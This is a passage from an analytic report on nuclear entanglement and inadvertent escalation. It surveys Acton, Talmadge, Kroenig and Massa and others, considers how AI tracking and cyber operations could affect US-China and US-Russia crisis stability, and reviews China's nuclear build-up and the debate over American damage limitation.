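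Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike on such equipment that is meant to weaken an enemy's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear ones. He gives four reasons why the risk of such attacks is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons can reach more of the equipment than before, and more of it serves both conventional and nuclear operations. The United States has cut back-up systems since the Cold War to save money. American, Russian and Chinese war plans increasingly include attacks on an enemy's sensors and communications.

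New conventional weapons can give an enemy a reason to attack early-warning sensors. Of the large American ground radars that warn of ballistic missiles, only the one at Fylingdales in England is likely to play much part in defending against conventional missiles. If Russia or China built conventional missiles with longer ranges, other American radars would take on that role, and an enemy would have a new reason to destroy them. Similarly, if the United States deployed conventional hypersonic gliders, Russia would probably use its early-warning satellites to detect them, which would give American planners a reason to attack those satellites.

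Acton's reasoning would also apply to commercial satellite networks if nuclear forces came to rely on them. A network of thousands of satellites is hard to destroy, which makes it attractive as a back-up for sending launch orders. But armed forces use the same kind of network to direct drones and ground troops, so an enemy would have strong conventional reasons to jam or hack it. The nuclear-armed state might be unable to tell which messages the enemy wanted to stop. Jamming over a wide area, or an attack through a flaw in the network's software, could be especially alarming.

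### How an attack on shared equipment could lead to nuclear use

Crisis instability is the pressure on a state to act before it loses its nuclear forces. Suppose that in a conventional war the United States destroys a Russian radar because Russia is using it to aim weapons at American satellites. Russia also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack, so its leaders now have a gap in their warning system and do not know whether attacks on their missiles will follow. They may disperse mobile launchers or issue nuclear threats, which American officials may mistake for preparations to strike first. In the extreme case, Russia fires a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) argues that China and Russia are more likely to feel this pressure than the United States because both already fear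 an American first strike.

The pressure is greater if the victim plans to launch on warning. China has shown increasing interest in this posture (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If it adopted the posture, even temporarily during a crisis, the loss of a radar or warning satellite could make Chinese leaders fear that their missiles would be destroyed in their silos without warning.

Misinterpreted warning can affect even a state that does not fear being disarmed. Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are shooting them down. Russia attacks the early-warning system that guides those defences, hoping to get more missiles through. The same system helps to defend the American homeland against a small nuclear attack, so officials in Washington could conclude that Russia is preparing one. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of policy,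 the United States threatened to consider nuclear use in response to attacks on nuclear warning and command systems. Acton considers less extreme responses more likely in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), a summary of his argument. The United States might threaten nuclear use, or attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia with conventional missiles. Such a strike could widen a war that both sides had been trying to limit.

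The damage-limitation window is the period in which a state believes it could still limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. Suppose China starts attacking American satellites during a conventional war. Officials in Washington may correctly judge that Beijing has no plan to use nuclear weapons, but they also know that they need the satellites to find mobile missiles and guide interceptors. If the war turned nuclear a week later, it might be too late to limit the damage. They therefore have a reason to act immediately, even though they do not expect a nuclear attack.

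Acton later added a preface to the article because some readers thought he was saying the United States could disarm Russia or China. He believes that American damage limitation would almost certainly fail. But the United States openly plans for it, and political leaders in a large war might be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how likely it was to fail. The window can therefore cause escalation even if Russia and China have survivable forces.

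### Spying that looks like sabotage

Every nuclear-armed state has a defensive reason to watch its rivals' nuclear forces for signs that they are preparing to attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains why doing this by hacking carries special risks. An intruder in a command network might learn what satellites cannot show, such as the positions of dispersed launchers. But if the victim's engineers find the intruder's code, they have several reasons for alarm.

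Engineers who find an intruder's code may not know whether it only copies data or can also disable equipment. Working this out takes time, and a crisis may move faster than the analysis. Even if they establish that the code can only spy, the intruder could use the same security flaw to install something destructive until the engineers find and repair the flaw.

Confirmed spying is also threatening, because stolen location data could guide a strike. Engineers who discover an intrusion know that at least one of their defences has failed, whereas a missile crew under camouflage netting usually cannot tell whether the netting has fooled a satellite.

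A state that discovers an intrusion may not know how far the code has spread. In *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a Carnegie volume that presents Russian and Chinese views, Zhao and Li write that a state under pressure might be unable to examine the whole intrusion and have to assume the worst. The intruder might consider its access minor because it cannot do damage, while the victim imagines that someone is about to alter critical data.

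Malicious code can also reach a nuclear network by accident. A state might attack only the computers that support conventional forces, but its code could spread through a connection the planners did not know about. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and each of these systems is a possible link between nuclear and conventional networks. Planners can estimate how often a bomb will miss and what stands near its target, but they have much less evidence for predicting where malicious software will spread, because they cannot test it on the real network beforehand.

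A victim might also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that someone had broken into American military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official, they assumed Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. In a crisis between two nuclear powers, an intrusion by a third country's spies could lead to the same mistake with much worse consequences.

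Fear of hacking can cause a false alarm even when there is no intruder. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an enemy has begun to sabotage its command system. If its engineers would notice nine out of ten such attacks, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 2 percent. If they would notice only one in ten, finding nothing should lower it only to about 18 percent. An ordinary breakdown in an ageing system could then look like evidence of sabotage, and the operators might prefer that explanation if they would otherwise be blamed.

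There is little direct evidence of governments reacting this way. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines Chinese and American leaders' views and practices, and acknowledges that other researchers have found little sign that cyber capabilities affect conflicts between states. It still concludes that the risk in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed", because groundwork for a cyberattack is hard to distinguish from espionage.

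### How a conventional war could threaten China's deterrent

In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) applied the idea of inadvertent escalation to a war between China and the United States. American attacks on missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems would threaten China's ability to retaliate, and Chinese leaders would be inclined to view this threat especially pessimistically in wartime. They could reasonably fear that the United States was destroying their nuclear forces with conventional weapons or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. Talmadge argues that China might then use a few nuclear weapons to gain a military advantage or to force the United States to stop.

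Whether conventional attacks reach nuclear forces depends largely on how the United States would fight. In *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, an essay republished in the magazine Majalla, Talmadge writes that since the Cold War the United States has fought by striking deep inside enemy territory and quickly destroying key military assets. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* finds that changes in this style of war make attacks on an enemy's nuclear command system more likely, even when Washington is trying to prevent escalation.

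Zhao and Li, writing from Beijing, consider the danger real and growing but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe. They interviewed Chinese specialists and found that few had given it much thought. China has had only one serious nuclear crisis, with the Soviet Union in 1969. Its system compartmentalises information, so experts who attend international meetings may not know how the nuclear forces operate. Most of them fully trust China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and some suspect that American warnings about escalation are meant to hold back China's military modernisation.

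Some Western analysts think China mixes its nuclear and conventional missiles deliberately, so that an enemy will hesitate to attack either. Zhao and Li found no hard evidence of this and attribute the mixing mainly to engineering and logistical convenience. They add that China is now reluctant to separate the forces because it is discovering that mixing them offers some protection.

China and the United States also interpret the same actions differently. Some Chinese experts have proposed destroying American early-warning satellites in a war over Taiwan, so that more conventional missiles would get past American defences. They expect Washington to understand that the purpose is limited, because China plainly could not disarm the United States. Zhao and Li think these experts overlook the possibility that American officials would expect a small nuclear strike intended to frighten them. But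 most of the Chinese experts Zhao and Li interviewed doubted that anti-satellite weapons would be of much use, so the United States may overestimate how likely China is to use them, and may attack the weapons too early.

### When the activity is defensive

In 2016, the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, to defend South Korea against North Korean missiles. Chinese experts concluded that its real target was China, because THAAD is most useful against missiles with ranges of more than 1,000 kilometres and the Korean Peninsula is only about 900 kilometres long. They also feared that its radar could track Chinese intercontinental missiles as they released their warheads and decoys, helping American defences distinguish between the two.

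American officials replied that THAAD could stop North Korea's shorter-range missiles but would have very little effect on China's deterrent. Yin Zhuo, whom Zhao and Li describe as a retired Chinese major general, nevertheless argued that China should consider striking THAAD at the start of a war with the United States. Even if both sides were honest about their intentions, Beijing would regard such a strike as restoring the security of its nuclear forces, while Washington and Seoul would see it as an unprovoked attack on a defence against North Korea.

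In December 2016, the Chinese navy seized one of two American underwater drones operating in the South China Sea. Chinese reports implied that it did so because the drones threatened China's missile submarines. A drone near a naval base can collect data on both attack submarines and missile submarines, and its operator may have no way to show which kind it was sent to find. Acton, Li and Zhao add that commanders may take greater risks with drones because no crew is aboard.

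Russian planners worry about a larger threat they call "air-space war", in which NATO attacks Russia with conventional missiles and aircraft for days or weeks, as it attacked Yugoslavia in 1999. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, who wrote the volume's Russian chapter, think such a campaign would be very unlikely to disarm Russia. But Sergei Sukhanov, a leading designer of Russian strategic defences, has argued that Russia cannot block every attack and must therefore force the enemy to stop. The three authors take this to include limited nuclear use.

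Russia keeps missile submarines and strategic bombers at the same bases as conventional ships and aircraft, for cost and administrative reasons. A conventional strike on one of these bases could destroy nuclear weapons by accident. If Russia lost its early-warning satellites, it might start preparing its intercontinental missiles for launch. Under its normal procedures, it would probably still wait to launch them until its ground radars detected an attack or were destroyed.

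Russian specialists disagree about whether hacking could disable the command system. The chapter argues that the system is too isolated and well protected for a cyberattack to succeed, although radio links to warning satellites are more vulnerable. The influential Russian scholar Sergey Rogov has described cyber weapons as probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole command system. His fear could affect escalation even if the chapter is right about the engineering.

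### Reasons to think the risk is small

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that strategists have exaggerated the danger. They complain that writers on entanglement speak vaguely of "spirals" and "pressures" without explaining why a leader would choose to start a nuclear war. The usual answer is that the leader must use the weapons or lose them. Kroenig and Massa call this a false dilemma because leaders almost always have other options. They add that a leader would have to prefer nuclear use to those options, and that striking first would be hard to carry out.

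This is a strong objection to any theory in which a weaker country tries to disarm a stronger one at the last moment. It is a weaker objection to Acton's argument, in which threats, dispersal and conventional strikes are the more likely steps. A country that did use nuclear weapons would more likely fire a few to frighten its opponent and keep others in reserve. The disagreement is then about whether leaders would expect this limited use to end the attacks or to bring nuclear retaliation on their own country.

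Kroenig and Massa also examine the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and find no case in which dual-use weapons led to nuclear escalation. These cases show that states can live with ambiguity for decades, but they are a weak test of what would happen if one nuclear power bombed another's missiles, radars and command posts for weeks. Soviet and American forces never fought a large war against each other, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have fought only limited conflicts since both became nuclear powers.

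Entanglement may even discourage attacks. The Atlantic Council's summary of Kroenig and Massa's work suggests that leaders may decide that striking dual-use weapons is too risky. It also argues that such weapons make a disarming strike harder to plan, because the attacker does not know how many targets are nuclear. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear strategy, treats fear of inadvertent escalation as a restraint on war. But this fear can restrain an attacker only if an attack could lead to escalation, so entanglement can make war less likely but more dangerous if it happens.

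Wu (2022), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, reached the most reassuring conclusion about China, judging the risk that a major conventional war would inadvertently turn nuclear to be extremely low. He examined use-it-or-lose-it pressure, unauthorised or accidental launches, and damage limitation, taking into account the survivability of China's forces and the workings of its command system. But in his own modelling, he found China's ability to retaliate far from assured. Kroenig and Massa quote earlier work in which he expected Chinese leaders to face high use-it-or-lose-it pressure. At a Belfer Center seminar, he named the vulnerability of China's nuclear forces, the unplanned mixing of its missiles and the confusion of war as causes of escalation.

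In Wu's assessment, the risk will stay low only if both countries take precautions and restrain themselves in planning and fighting. Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, relies on a similar assumption. In 2015 he put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". Replying to Talmadge in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (Arcanum, 2018), he stressed that the threshold for nuclear use is very high and disputed her premise that the United States would immediately launch an all-out air and missile assault. If he is right about how the United States would fight, the first steps in Talmadge's account are less likely.

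### What AI could change

Posen, Acton and Talmadge worked out these mechanisms before today's AI systems existed, so applying them to AI is an inference. A commander may want to attack conventional launchers and leave nuclear ones alone. If the software searching for launchers cannot tell them apart, nuclear launchers will be on the target list. If it can, someone has to keep a list of nuclear launchers to avoid, and that list would be just as useful for a counterforce attack. More accurate software would therefore reduce accidental strikes on nuclear launchers but give the rival more reason to fear deliberate ones.

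The rival also has no practical way to check which of these tasks the software performs, so even a sincere promise to search only for conventional forces would be hard to believe, particularly from a state that openly plans for damage limitation.

Faster targeting would make accidental strikes more likely before leaders could review what was happening. If a share *s* of the launchers that an attacker strikes have a nuclear role, the chance of hitting at least one in *n* strikes is

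1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If one launcher in every 20 is nuclear, ten strikes on launchers chosen at random have a 40 percent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher, and 60 strikes have a 95 percent chance. An army that used AI to attack 60 launchers in the time it once needed for ten would have to be much better at telling nuclear launchers from conventional ones to keep the risk the same.

AI could also lead officials to believe that the damage-limitation window is wider. A map that appears to show most of an enemy's nuclear launchers, whether or not it is accurate, makes damage limitation look more valuable to them. They would then see an attack on the satellites that supply the map's data as a greater loss.

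AI could increase some risks of cyber operations and reduce others. An AI agent that chooses its own path through a conventional military network might enter a nuclear one that its operators had meant to avoid. By making hacking cheaper, AI would also increase the number of countries and groups that could be behind an intrusion. But defenders could use AI to analyse suspicious code in minutes, shortening the dangerous period when they do not know what it does.

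### A war over Taiwan, step by step

Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* considers nuclear conflict between the two countries unlikely by 2030, but finds that a crisis over Taiwan would create the sharpest pressures. As a hypothetical example, China invades Taiwan, and the United States uses an AI system to find Chinese attack submarines and launchers for the DF-26, a missile that threatens American ships and air bases. The United States has no plan to attack China's nuclear forces.

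| Stage | What American commanders know | What Chinese leaders know |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime, the United States collects images of launchers and recordings of submarines | They want to protect ships and bases, but their data include nuclear units | American satellites and drones watch both kinds of force, and American policy includes damage limitation |
| Launchers disperse and submarines leave port | Where the system has found them, but not which missiles carry nuclear warheads | Which missiles carry nuclear warheads, but not which ones the Americans have found |
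| American forces attack launchers | They chose targets for conventional reasons, but cannot be sure what they hit | Which units have stopped answering, but not whether the Americans meant to hit nuclear ones |
| China attacks American satellites | Their coverage is shrinking, but they do not know what China will do next | They want to protect their conventional forces, but do not know how Washington will interpret the attack |

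The DF-26 can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead on the same missile body, and crews can swap one for the other quickly. Even a perfect photograph of the launcher may not show which it carries, though signals or escort vehicles might give a clue. Acton argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that confusion before launch may be more dangerous than confusion about a missile in flight, partly because it can last much longer and gives leaders time for a wider range of actions.

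Suppose the system finds nuclear and conventional launchers equally easily, and a third of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role. If American forces destroy 12 launchers, they will on average destroy four with a nuclear role, and the chance that they destroy none is less than 1 percent. Some of those four may have been carrying conventional warheads, since China normally stores its nuclear warheads separately. Chinese leaders could know which warheads the launchers were carrying, but American commanders probably would not.

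If four of the 12 launchers lost were nuclear, a careful analyst in Beijing could treat that as strong evidence of a conventional campaign. If the attacker ignored the difference between nuclear and conventional launchers, exactly four of the 12 losses would be nuclear about 24 percent of the time. If the attacker aimed mainly at nuclear launchers, so that each target had an 80 percent chance of being nuclear, that result would occur only about 0.05 percent of the time.

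The analyst needs accurate reports to make this calculation, however, and American attacks on radars and communications would delay them. A brigade that has stopped answering may be hiding, cut off or destroyed. The calculation also leaves out what the Americans could do next. Software that looks for long, heavy trucks would probably flag the intercontinental missile launchers that China depends on to retaliate against the United States itself. Chinese leaders might accept that Washington had not yet targeted these launchers and still worry that it knew where they were.

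The same thing happens at sea. American underwater drones wait near the submarine base on Hainan and follow every boat that leaves, because they detect a submarine before the software can identify its type. Two of the boats turn out to be missile submarines. The drones' operators may tell them to break off, but Chinese commanders cannot know this, so they send ships and aircraft to drive the drones away. American officers, who believe they are hunting attack submarines, may see this as a sudden and unexplained escalation. If an American submarine then sinks a missile submarine by mistake, China loses one of only six, along with up to 12 nuclear missiles.

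By now the war may be going badly for China, whose leaders could face serious political and personal consequences if the invasion failed. Defense Priorities' *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear* argues that battlefield setbacks could make them more willing to use nuclear weapons, even if they had not planned to before the war. They would still have good reasons to hold back, including their no-first-use pledge, the surviving missiles in tunnels and the certainty that the United States could retaliate on a vast scale. A less drastic choice would be to attack the satellites that are finding their launchers.

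That attack protects China's conventional missiles, but it also damages systems that the United States relies on for nuclear warning and damage limitation. American officials have to decide whether China is trying to save its launchers or preparing a nuclear strike. They have also unintentionally made a map of China's intercontinental missile launchers. Because the launchers are moving, the map could be useless within hours without the satellites. Any official who believes that damage limitation could work therefore has a reason to argue for using the map before it goes out of date, even though neither government began the war planning to use nuclear weapons.

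## How states react when they doubt their second strike

A government that loses confidence in its second strike can respond without starting a war. It can build more weapons, hide the ones it has, prepare to fire them sooner, or attack whatever is finding them. Some of these reactions make a nuclear force safer without threatening anyone, while others create new ways for a war to begin, so the danger from AI surveillance and hacking depends partly on which ones the government chooses.

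### What a worried government can do

The simplest reaction is to build more weapons. If a state wants *W* warheads to survive and expects a share *s* of its arsenal to survive, it needs *W* ÷ *s* warheads. For 50 survivors, it needs 100 warheads if half would survive and 500 if only a tenth would. Better tracking can therefore lead to a large build-up even if the state's aims stay the same. A rival that counts 500 warheads cannot tell from the number alone that their owner expects to lose 450. Extra warheads do not help a state that fears its launch orders will not get through.

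Dispersal moves launchers out of garrisons and submarines out of port, the places where they are easiest to destroy. In a crisis, dispersal can look like preparation for an attack, and it gives a rival that planned to strike the garrisons a reason to do so before the launchers leave. Frequent patrols in peacetime cause less alarm, but they wear out vehicles and give the rival's software more examples to learn from. A state that stores its warheads separately, as China mostly does, would also have to hand them to many more crews.

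Launch on warning allows silo missiles to retaliate even if they could not survive a strike, but leaders have to decide whether an alarm is real. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a convincing false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If leaders put the chance of an attack on a given day in peacetime at one in a million, they would be only about 1 percent sure that an alarm was real. If they put it at one in 100 during a crisis, they would be about 99 percent sure. A state that adopts launch on warning because it fears a disarming strike is therefore especially likely to believe a false alarm.

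Leaders can also delegate launch authority so that an attack on the command system cannot prevent retaliation, but this increases the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances. Automating the launch would remove the risk that an officer disobeys, but it would also remove a person who might notice a computer error.

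A government might also automate its launch system to make its threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening countries that might help it. They found that explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones, and found some, though inconsistent, evidence that automation made explicit threats more credible or effective. Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. Survey answers are a weak guide to behaviour in a real crisis, but these suggest that even a government with a survivable force might be tempted to automate.

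Attacking a rival's satellites can hide launchers only while the satellites are out of action, so the launchers would have to use that time to reach places the rival had not mapped. If the rival had thousands of cheap satellites, the attacker would probably have to jam or hack them. The rival might also mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

A state could instead sabotage the rival's AI by corrupting its training data, breaking into its software or damaging its data centres. Secret sabotage, like other hidden cyber operations, does not deter the rival, because the rival does not know about it. If the state secretly makes the rival's tracking software miss a fifth of the state's launchers, those launchers are safer, but the rival still trusts the software and may attack because of it. Destroying a data centre would be harder to hide and could start a war, and the rival could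 still use any trained model it had already copied elsewhere.

### The Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s

The Soviet Union had good reason to doubt its second strike, because American submarines were following its missile submarines and American missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten its silos. The Soviet armed forces responded in several of these ways at once.

At sea, the Soviet navy built quieter submarines and kept more of them in bastions. A missile with a range of about 7,800 kilometres, which entered service in the 1970s, let the submarines strike the United States from the Barents Sea. Soviet designers had started work on the missile in the 1960s, before the Walker spy ring exposed the weakness of Soviet submarines, so it was not simply a response to that discovery. Staying in home waters made the submarines harder to follow but also created the danger of inadvertent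 attack that Posen described.

The Soviet Union built an arsenal that eventually exceeded 10,000 strategic warheads. In 1985 it began to deploy the SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, and soon afterwards put another, the SS-24, on trains. Mobile missiles were a sensible answer to accurate American warheads, because an accurate warhead is of little use if the attacker does not know where the target is.

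The Soviet Union also prepared to retaliate faster and without its leaders. In September 1983, its new early-warning satellites reported an American missile attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a malfunction and told his superiors so. Michael Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That may overstate the danger, since senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch. Perimeter, which entered service two years later, made retaliation possible even if Soviet leaders were killed, and so reduced the pressure on them to fire on an uncertain warning.

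This record supports only part of the case for alarm. Doubts about its second strike never led the Soviet Union to attack, and its mobile missiles and quieter submarines made its force harder to destroy. But those improvements took years, and in the meantime it also relied on a warning system that failed. It is hard to say how much of the build-up was a response to American counterforce, since the Soviet Union was competing with the United States in almost every kind of weapon.

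### China's long tolerance of a weak second strike

China's experience suggests that doubt about a second strike does not always lead quickly to danger. In the mid-1990s, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and they were exposed to attack because crews had to fuel them before launch. It still kept its force small.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that China's leaders have always built their nuclear force against whichever country they regarded as the main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped expanding its arsenal once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It could barely retaliate against the United States, but the two countries were then almost allies. China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary only after 2011, and Zhang dates the decision on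 the size of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. On this account, a state reacts strongly to a weak second strike only when it also fears the country that could exploit that weakness.

In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) recorded what Chinese strategists thought shortly before the build-up. They read military textbooks and more than 60 articles from a Chinese military journal, and in 2014 they interviewed experts in Beijing, though not the officers who planned for or operated the missile force. Most of the experts saw missile defence as the greatest threat. They doubted that American conventional missiles could disarm China, because the United States did not know where China's hidden and mobile missiles were.

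Better surveillance could remove that protection. One military scholar worried that a single aircraft or spacecraft could find a launcher and immediately destroy it, leaving China no time to react. Another expert feared that the United States might destroy nuclear missiles with conventional weapons, claim it had mistaken them for conventional missiles, and repeat this until little of the force remained.

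To discourage the United States from attacking its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, China left some doubt about whether its no-first-use pledge would still apply after such an attack. This was inexpensive, but Cunningham and Fravel thought it could backfire by making American officials suspect that China would abandon the pledge in a crisis, which would give them more reason to plan a pre-emptive attack.

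### The build-up and its possible causes

In 2006, Lieber and Press predicted that growing American capabilities would push China and Russia towards larger forces and more offensive postures. Cunningham and Fravel later expected China to keep its strategy of assured retaliation and expand its force modestly. Both forecasts were partly right. China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but its force has grown far more than Cunningham and Fravel expected. In 2015, China had about 40 missiles that could reach the continental United States. Kristensen and colleagues now count 475 launchers for such missiles, and more than 300 of these may have missiles assigned.

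A force of this size could still serve the old aim. At an unofficial meeting with Americans, a Chinese participant suggested that China needed 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors. With 44 American interceptors, that makes 144. If China needed that many missiles to survive a first strike, and planners expected only 30 percent of the force to survive, it would need 480 missiles, almost exactly the number of launchers it has today. There is no evidence that planners used this rule, but the calculation shows that pessimism about survival could explain much of the growth.

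China's decision to build so many silos is more puzzling, because it came after two decades of shifting towards mobile missiles. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, suggests that China may be moving towards launch on warning, or may have lost confidence in its mobile launchers because of their survivability, communications or cost. If Chinese planners think satellites will eventually find these launchers, silos could help by forcing an attacker to use many warheads, or by keeping missiles ready to launch before those warheads land.

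In 2014 Chinese experts were still arguing about launch on warning. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, described it as compatible with no first use. Opponents replied that it would break the pledge, that China's arsenal was too small to use this way, and that China would not know whether an incoming missile was aimed at a nuclear or a conventional target until the missile hit.

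China has since acquired much of the equipment, including about five early-warning satellites by early 2025. It also practises firing quickly. In a November 2021 exercise that Kristensen and colleagues describe, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard drill was to leave, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. It is unclear from reports of the exercise whether the unit was nuclear.

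The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report states that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards being able to launch before an enemy first strike lands, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. This wording does not establish that China has adopted launch on warning. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) adds that the Pentagon found warhead production was slower than in previous years, but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

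American forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. The Pentagon has also stopped repeating its projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

Zhang thinks fear for the survival of China's forces is the main cause of the build-up. Cunningham thinks American capabilities are only part of the explanation, because the reaction is so much larger than earlier ones. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* emphasises China's wish to avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan. The table compares these explanations with others common in Washington.

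| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of American counterforce and missile defence | Chinese experts' long-standing concerns, new early-warning satellites | Why the reaction is so much larger than before |
| A shield against American nuclear threats in a war over Taiwan | Xi's reported order that the armed forces be able to take Taiwan by 2027 | Whether plans for conventional war influence nuclear planning |
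| Coercing neighbours or fighting a limited nuclear war | The accurate DF-26 missile, possible work on low-yield warheads | Why most of the growth is in intercontinental missiles |
| Status | The long association of the bomb with national pride and great-power standing | Why Beijing has barely acknowledged the new silos |
| Changes among leaders and within the bureaucracy | The sudden shift from decades of restraint | Which people or organisations pushed for it, and why |

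The first two causes are compatible, since a government preparing for a war over Taiwan would worry more about whether its nuclear force could survive it. They also explain the emphasis on long-range missiles better than plans for a limited war do. Doubt about the second strike is therefore probably a major cause of the build-up, but not the only one.

If Zhang's dates are right, Beijing decided to expand before today's AI models existed, so recent AI cannot explain the original decision. It may still affect how far the expansion goes. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Researchers warned in these studies that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles faster. The studies show what worries Chinese researchers, but not which worries have changed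 government plans.

### The dispute over American damage limitation

In *The Nukes We Need*, a 2009 article in Foreign Affairs, Lieber and Press argue that the United States should keep and improve its counterforce capabilities. A nuclear-armed country that is losing a conventional war may use a few nuclear weapons to force the United States to stop. An American threat to destroy its cities in return would be hard to believe, because doing so would kill millions of people and invite retaliation. A threat to destroy the country's remaining weapons would be more believable, and carrying it out might save American and allied lives.

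Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, reach the opposite conclusion about China. They accept that damage limitation could have real benefits. It could partly protect the United States in a nuclear war, strengthen its position in a crisis, and reassure allies who might otherwise build their own nuclear weapons. But they think the United States should give it up for three main reasons:

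- China could make damage limitation impossible by deploying more mobile missiles, unless the United States found a reliable way to track them.
- The United States does not need it to defend its allies. Glaser and Fetter thought that American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, could keep China from winning a major conventional war. The risk that such a war would turn nuclear would also help deter China.
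- Pursuing it would strain relations and make Chinese leaders fear a pre-emptive attack, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons early.

Glaser and Fetter also ask how much protection would count as success. In the 1960s, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" of the Soviet Union as killing 20 to 25 percent of its people and destroying half its industry. Later research that included the effects of fires found that 40 one-megaton weapons could kill 20 percent of Americans. In 2016, China's long-range missiles had the destructive power of roughly 45 to 90 such weapons, so the United States could have kept the damage below McNamara's threshold by destroying about half of the missiles. Glaser and Fetter warn that this threshold may be a poor guide, because McNamara used it to show that damage limitation was hopeless, and a president might regard far less destruction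 as unacceptable.

Changes since then help both sides. Glaser and Fetter cited a forecast of slightly more than 100 Chinese intercontinental missiles by 2030, but China already has several times as many launchers, which makes damage limitation harder and strengthens their first reason. Their second reason depends on the conventional balance, which they already saw moving in China's favour. If the United States can no longer rely on its conventional forces to protect Taiwan or Japan, Lieber and Press can argue that it needs counterforce more than it did in 2016.

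Glaser and Fetter have the stronger case on China, because pursuing damage limitation does harm whether or not it works. Zhang similarly expects China's build-up to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce that Washington chooses to build. American restraint might achieve less if China is also expanding its arsenal because of Taiwan or for status. Lieber and Press have a better case on North Korea, which has far fewer weapons and might use them early in a losing war.

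American policy is moving away from restraint. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites Golden Dome and a senior Pentagon official's call for limited nuclear options that could give the United States an advantage. It concludes that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

### When the fear or the confidence is mistaken

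A state can react to a capability that its rival does not have. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Their declared range of about 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet officials feared that the missiles could strike the city within minutes. If the officials planned for such a strike, they needed a warning system and launch procedures fast enough to respond in that time, whether or not the missiles could reach Moscow.

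Chinese fears of AI could have a similar effect. According to Stanciuc, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. If that applied to an attack on a mobile launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, with a missile that flies for 14 minutes, cutting a 20-minute decision to 90 seconds would reduce the barrage needed from about 75 warheads to 16. But even if AI made a 90-second decision possible, American leaders might not decide that quickly. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

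The United States would find it hard to correct an exaggerated Chinese fear of its tracking software. To show that the software often loses track of launchers, it would have to reveal when and how, which would teach China to hide them better. A general denial would convince few people in Beijing, since a government planning a disarming strike would issue the same denial. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that such gaps in perception increasingly shape the two countries' nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategy does.

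The attacker can also misjudge its own technology. Michael Horowitz describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology. At first they may expect too much and stop looking for its mistakes, a habit called automation bias. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust it too little even as it improves. With experience, their expectations move closer to what it can do. Not every technology follows this path, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test his argument on nuclear forces.

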